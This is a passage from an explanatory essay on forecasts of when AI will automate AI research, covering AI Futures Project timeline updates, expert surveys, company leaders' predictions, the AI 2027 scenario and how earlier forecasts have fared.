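| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| New estimates of other settings, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |

Most of this delay came from changes to how the model worked rather than from events in AI. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would keep growing twice as fast forever. This left out the fact that ideas get harder to find, which β represents in the growth equation. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

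The largest single correction changed the forecast by two years and concerned partial self-improvement. Forecasters can agree on every measurement of current AI and still differ by years because they make different assumptions about how much partial automation speeds up AI research.

### The estimates of 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that the time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the task length he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one year.

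*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on coding uplift instead of the time horizon. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and the method assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current factor of 2, a doubling time of five months and a factor of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

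Other defensible inputs change the date considerably. If the current factor is only 1.2, the top of the project's range from METR's study of developers, the same calculation gives May 2029. With the factor of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported and a doubling time of three and a half months, it gives May 2027. A reader of the post raised a deeper objection, that a tool could greatly speed up programmers and still be useless without them.

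A third method used revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement only weakly supports those dates, since the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The biggest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher, including these:

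| Method | Estimated date | Does it simulate further speed-up from automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 | No |
| Extending staff's estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 | No |
| The full model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Yes |

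The methods that leave out further speed-up from self-improvement forecast the automation of AI research only five to seventeen months later than the full model does. Self-improvement explains only part of that difference, because the full model also usually assumes that AI's research taste is already better. This suggests that the date for automating AI research no longer depends much on future self-improvement, although AI's help has already made the trends steeper. Future self-improvement has a much larger effect on what happens after that date.

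These forecasts rely heavily on METR's central estimates, which imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's low estimate of the total speed-up is 1.3, and if AI accounted for the same share of it, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.24. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching 1.7 by November. Either the model's forecast was too slow, as the project concluded, or METR's estimate may be too high.

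In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also reports that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. A forecast that moves several years in one direction and then about three in the other within a year should have a wider range than any single update suggests.

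### Asking experts

Surveys show what informed people believe, but each respondent decides privately whether to take self-improvement into account. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to the AI Futures Project, their median date was 2047 for unaided machines that could do every task better than people, and 2116 for machines that could fully take over every occupation.

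These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that outperforms people at every possible task could also do every job, so the second date should not be 69 years later than the first. The researchers' answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey gave them a year and asked how likely the milestone was by then, or gave them a probability and asked for the year. Most of them had probably not thought much about such dates.

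The survey's respondents also judged an argument about the feedback loop, which held that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly more than half thought there was at least an even chance that this was broadly right. Their answers concern what would follow automation, so they don't help estimate when automation will happen.

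In a smaller, more in-depth study, researchers interviewed 25 AI experts from companies and universities in 2025. According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of them thought that an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI research, and 20 saw this as a severe and urgent risk. However, someone who says it "could" happen might put the probability at 5 percent or 95 percent. The researchers also chose people who knew the subject well, so the result doesn't represent the whole field.

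People who run AI companies have given firmer dates. In *Import AI 455*, published on 4 May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a "likely chance (60%+)" that "no-human-involved AI R&D" would happen by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). He also put the chance by 2027 at 30 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If he meant the end of 2027, then given that it hasn't happened by that point, his forecasts imply about a 43 percent chance that it will happen in 2028 (30 of the remaining 70 points).

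OpenAI has set goals instead of giving a probability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He conceded that it might fail, and The Gentle Light also reports this about the second goal. Companies often set goals that they have less than an even chance of meeting, so March 2028 is not OpenAI's median forecast. "Intern" is too vague for outsiders to check whether the company met the first goal.

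Both men have inside knowledge and a commercial interest in bold forecasts. Clark says he reached his view reluctantly and based it on public information, so readers can at least examine his reasons.

### Partial help and full autonomy

Many apparent disagreements about dates come from people answering different questions. According to The Random Archivist's *2027*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", referring to recursive self-improvement. He meant that Google's researchers and its models were working together on the next models. The probability that RSI has begun is close to 100 percent if the term covers this kind of partial help. Clark's figure for 2027 is 30 percent if RSI means research without people.

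Even the small difference between nearly full and full automation matters. METR's simpler model gives a date of around 2032 for automating 99 percent of AI research. If that 99 percent became instantaneous and the last 1 percent still took people as long as before, research would be up to 100 times as fast, but people would limit its pace until the last 1 percent was automated too.

A forecast can also change as other people repeat it. Clark wrote about a system that could plausibly build its own successor. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described his prediction as an AI model fully training its successor, which is an event rather than an ability. A company might have a system with this ability for a year before letting it train a successor unsupervised, so the event is less likely than the ability by any given date.

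### Writing scenarios

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a scenario, a detailed description of one possible future. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, then discarded it and started again. They used trends, war games and expert comments, and wrote two endings. Self-improvement drives the second half of the plot, as each AI system speeds up work on its successor.

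Writing a forecast as a story exposes gaps that a graph can hide, such as what a government would do in the month after it learned of a breakthrough. But each added detail makes the story less likely, even as it makes it feel more likely. A scenario with ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely, has only about a 35 percent chance of happening in full.

The year in the title of AI 2027 was the single year its authors thought most likely. Their medians were somewhat later, though many readers took the title as the date the authors expected. Suppose a forecaster gives 15 percent to 2027, 13 to 2028, 11 to 2029, 9 to 2030 and the remaining 52 to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls after 2030.

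An Anthropic essay describes three scenarios: a stall, automation with people in charge, and AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic considers the stall unlikely but gives none of the three a date or a probability, so the scenarios would be hard to prove wrong. The essay also includes a more testable prediction that, if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks.

Anthropic had already made a bolder prediction, that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. The term meant, among other things, AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test and concluded that it was unlikely to come true. AI has since come much closer to that level in mathematics than most people would have guessed, but reaching it in most fields is far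 harder.

### How the forecasts have done

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimates imply a factor of about 1.7 at Anthropic by October, well above his range, though its low estimate would fall within it. Lifland and colleagues consider a factor of 1.2 for May. If Greenblatt meant an average over the year, a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 would bring the result much closer to his range. The comparison covers only Anthropic, one of the leading companies.

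In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reports another of his own errors. He had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, but he writes that it was around 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it was a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. A forecaster who relies on a single time horizon could therefore be far too cautious about some kinds of work and too optimistic about others.

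The makers of *AI 2027* grade their own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress had gone about 65 percent as fast as in the story. Some of the individual results were:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
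| Leading AI company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They later raised the overall figure to about 75 percent, and by August to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the method. They convert a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timetable. The 1.75 years from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become about 2.3 years at 75 percent of the pace, which puts the automation of coding in mid-2027.

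The figure that matters most for self-improvement is AI's boost to research. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, this boost was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted at that point. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had kept the average up, which hid the shortfall. Kokotajlo's team attributed part of the shortfall to having started with too high an estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

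By November, the same team thought that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this reversal may come from real AI progress during 2026, and some from different evidence, since METR's estimate used Anthropic's internal data. Naam argues that the scenario still greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research, because task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the scenario predicted. So *AI 2027* looks too slow if METR's estimate is right, but too fast when compared with OpenAI's record of real tasks. *AI 2027* deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to reveal this conflict.

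Older forecasts also have a mixed record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on how much computing the brain does, and he later changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to forecast it for the late 2020s, a date that looks much better now than it has for most of the years since. None of them needed a detailed account of self-improvement to make these forecasts.

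### From capability to social effect

Most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. AI could become able to automate all white-collar work while people are still doing much of it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as is technically possible, so they don't predict what governments and companies will allow.

The main forecasts of social effect depend on self-improvement to very different degrees:

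| Forecast | Expected effect on society | Role of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual change over decades | Almost none |
| Erdil and Barnett | Growth perhaps ten or more times faster | Not necessary, because extra output pays for more chips and machines |
| Anthropic's second scenario | A company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more | Partial, with people in charge |
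| AI Futures Project | Effects greater than those of the Industrial Revolution within a decade | Central |

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It calls this its biggest disagreement with them. If the loop stalled, the project would lose its main argument for rapid social change, while Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would hardly change.

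The project has examined the self-improvement loop far more closely than the step from superintelligence to social change. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked how long it would take such AI to cure all diseases or reverse ageing, and was told that the forecasters had put much less effort into those predictions because they mattered less for decisions. That may be reasonable if their main aim is to prevent a catastrophe. But it means that their dates for everything other than AI research rest on much rougher reasoning than the 33-parameter model behind their AI research dates.

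In a small pilot study in 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029 and how that would affect society. The experts thought such an acceleration more likely than the superforecasters did. Because the study had so few participants, its method is more useful than its results.

Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion very seriously, but they accept that even AI better than people at everything might not greatly speed up technological progress. Someone would still have to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and satisfy regulators. A forecast that AI will do all AI research by 2028 therefore leaves open whether a new lung drug will reach patients in 2030 or 2038.
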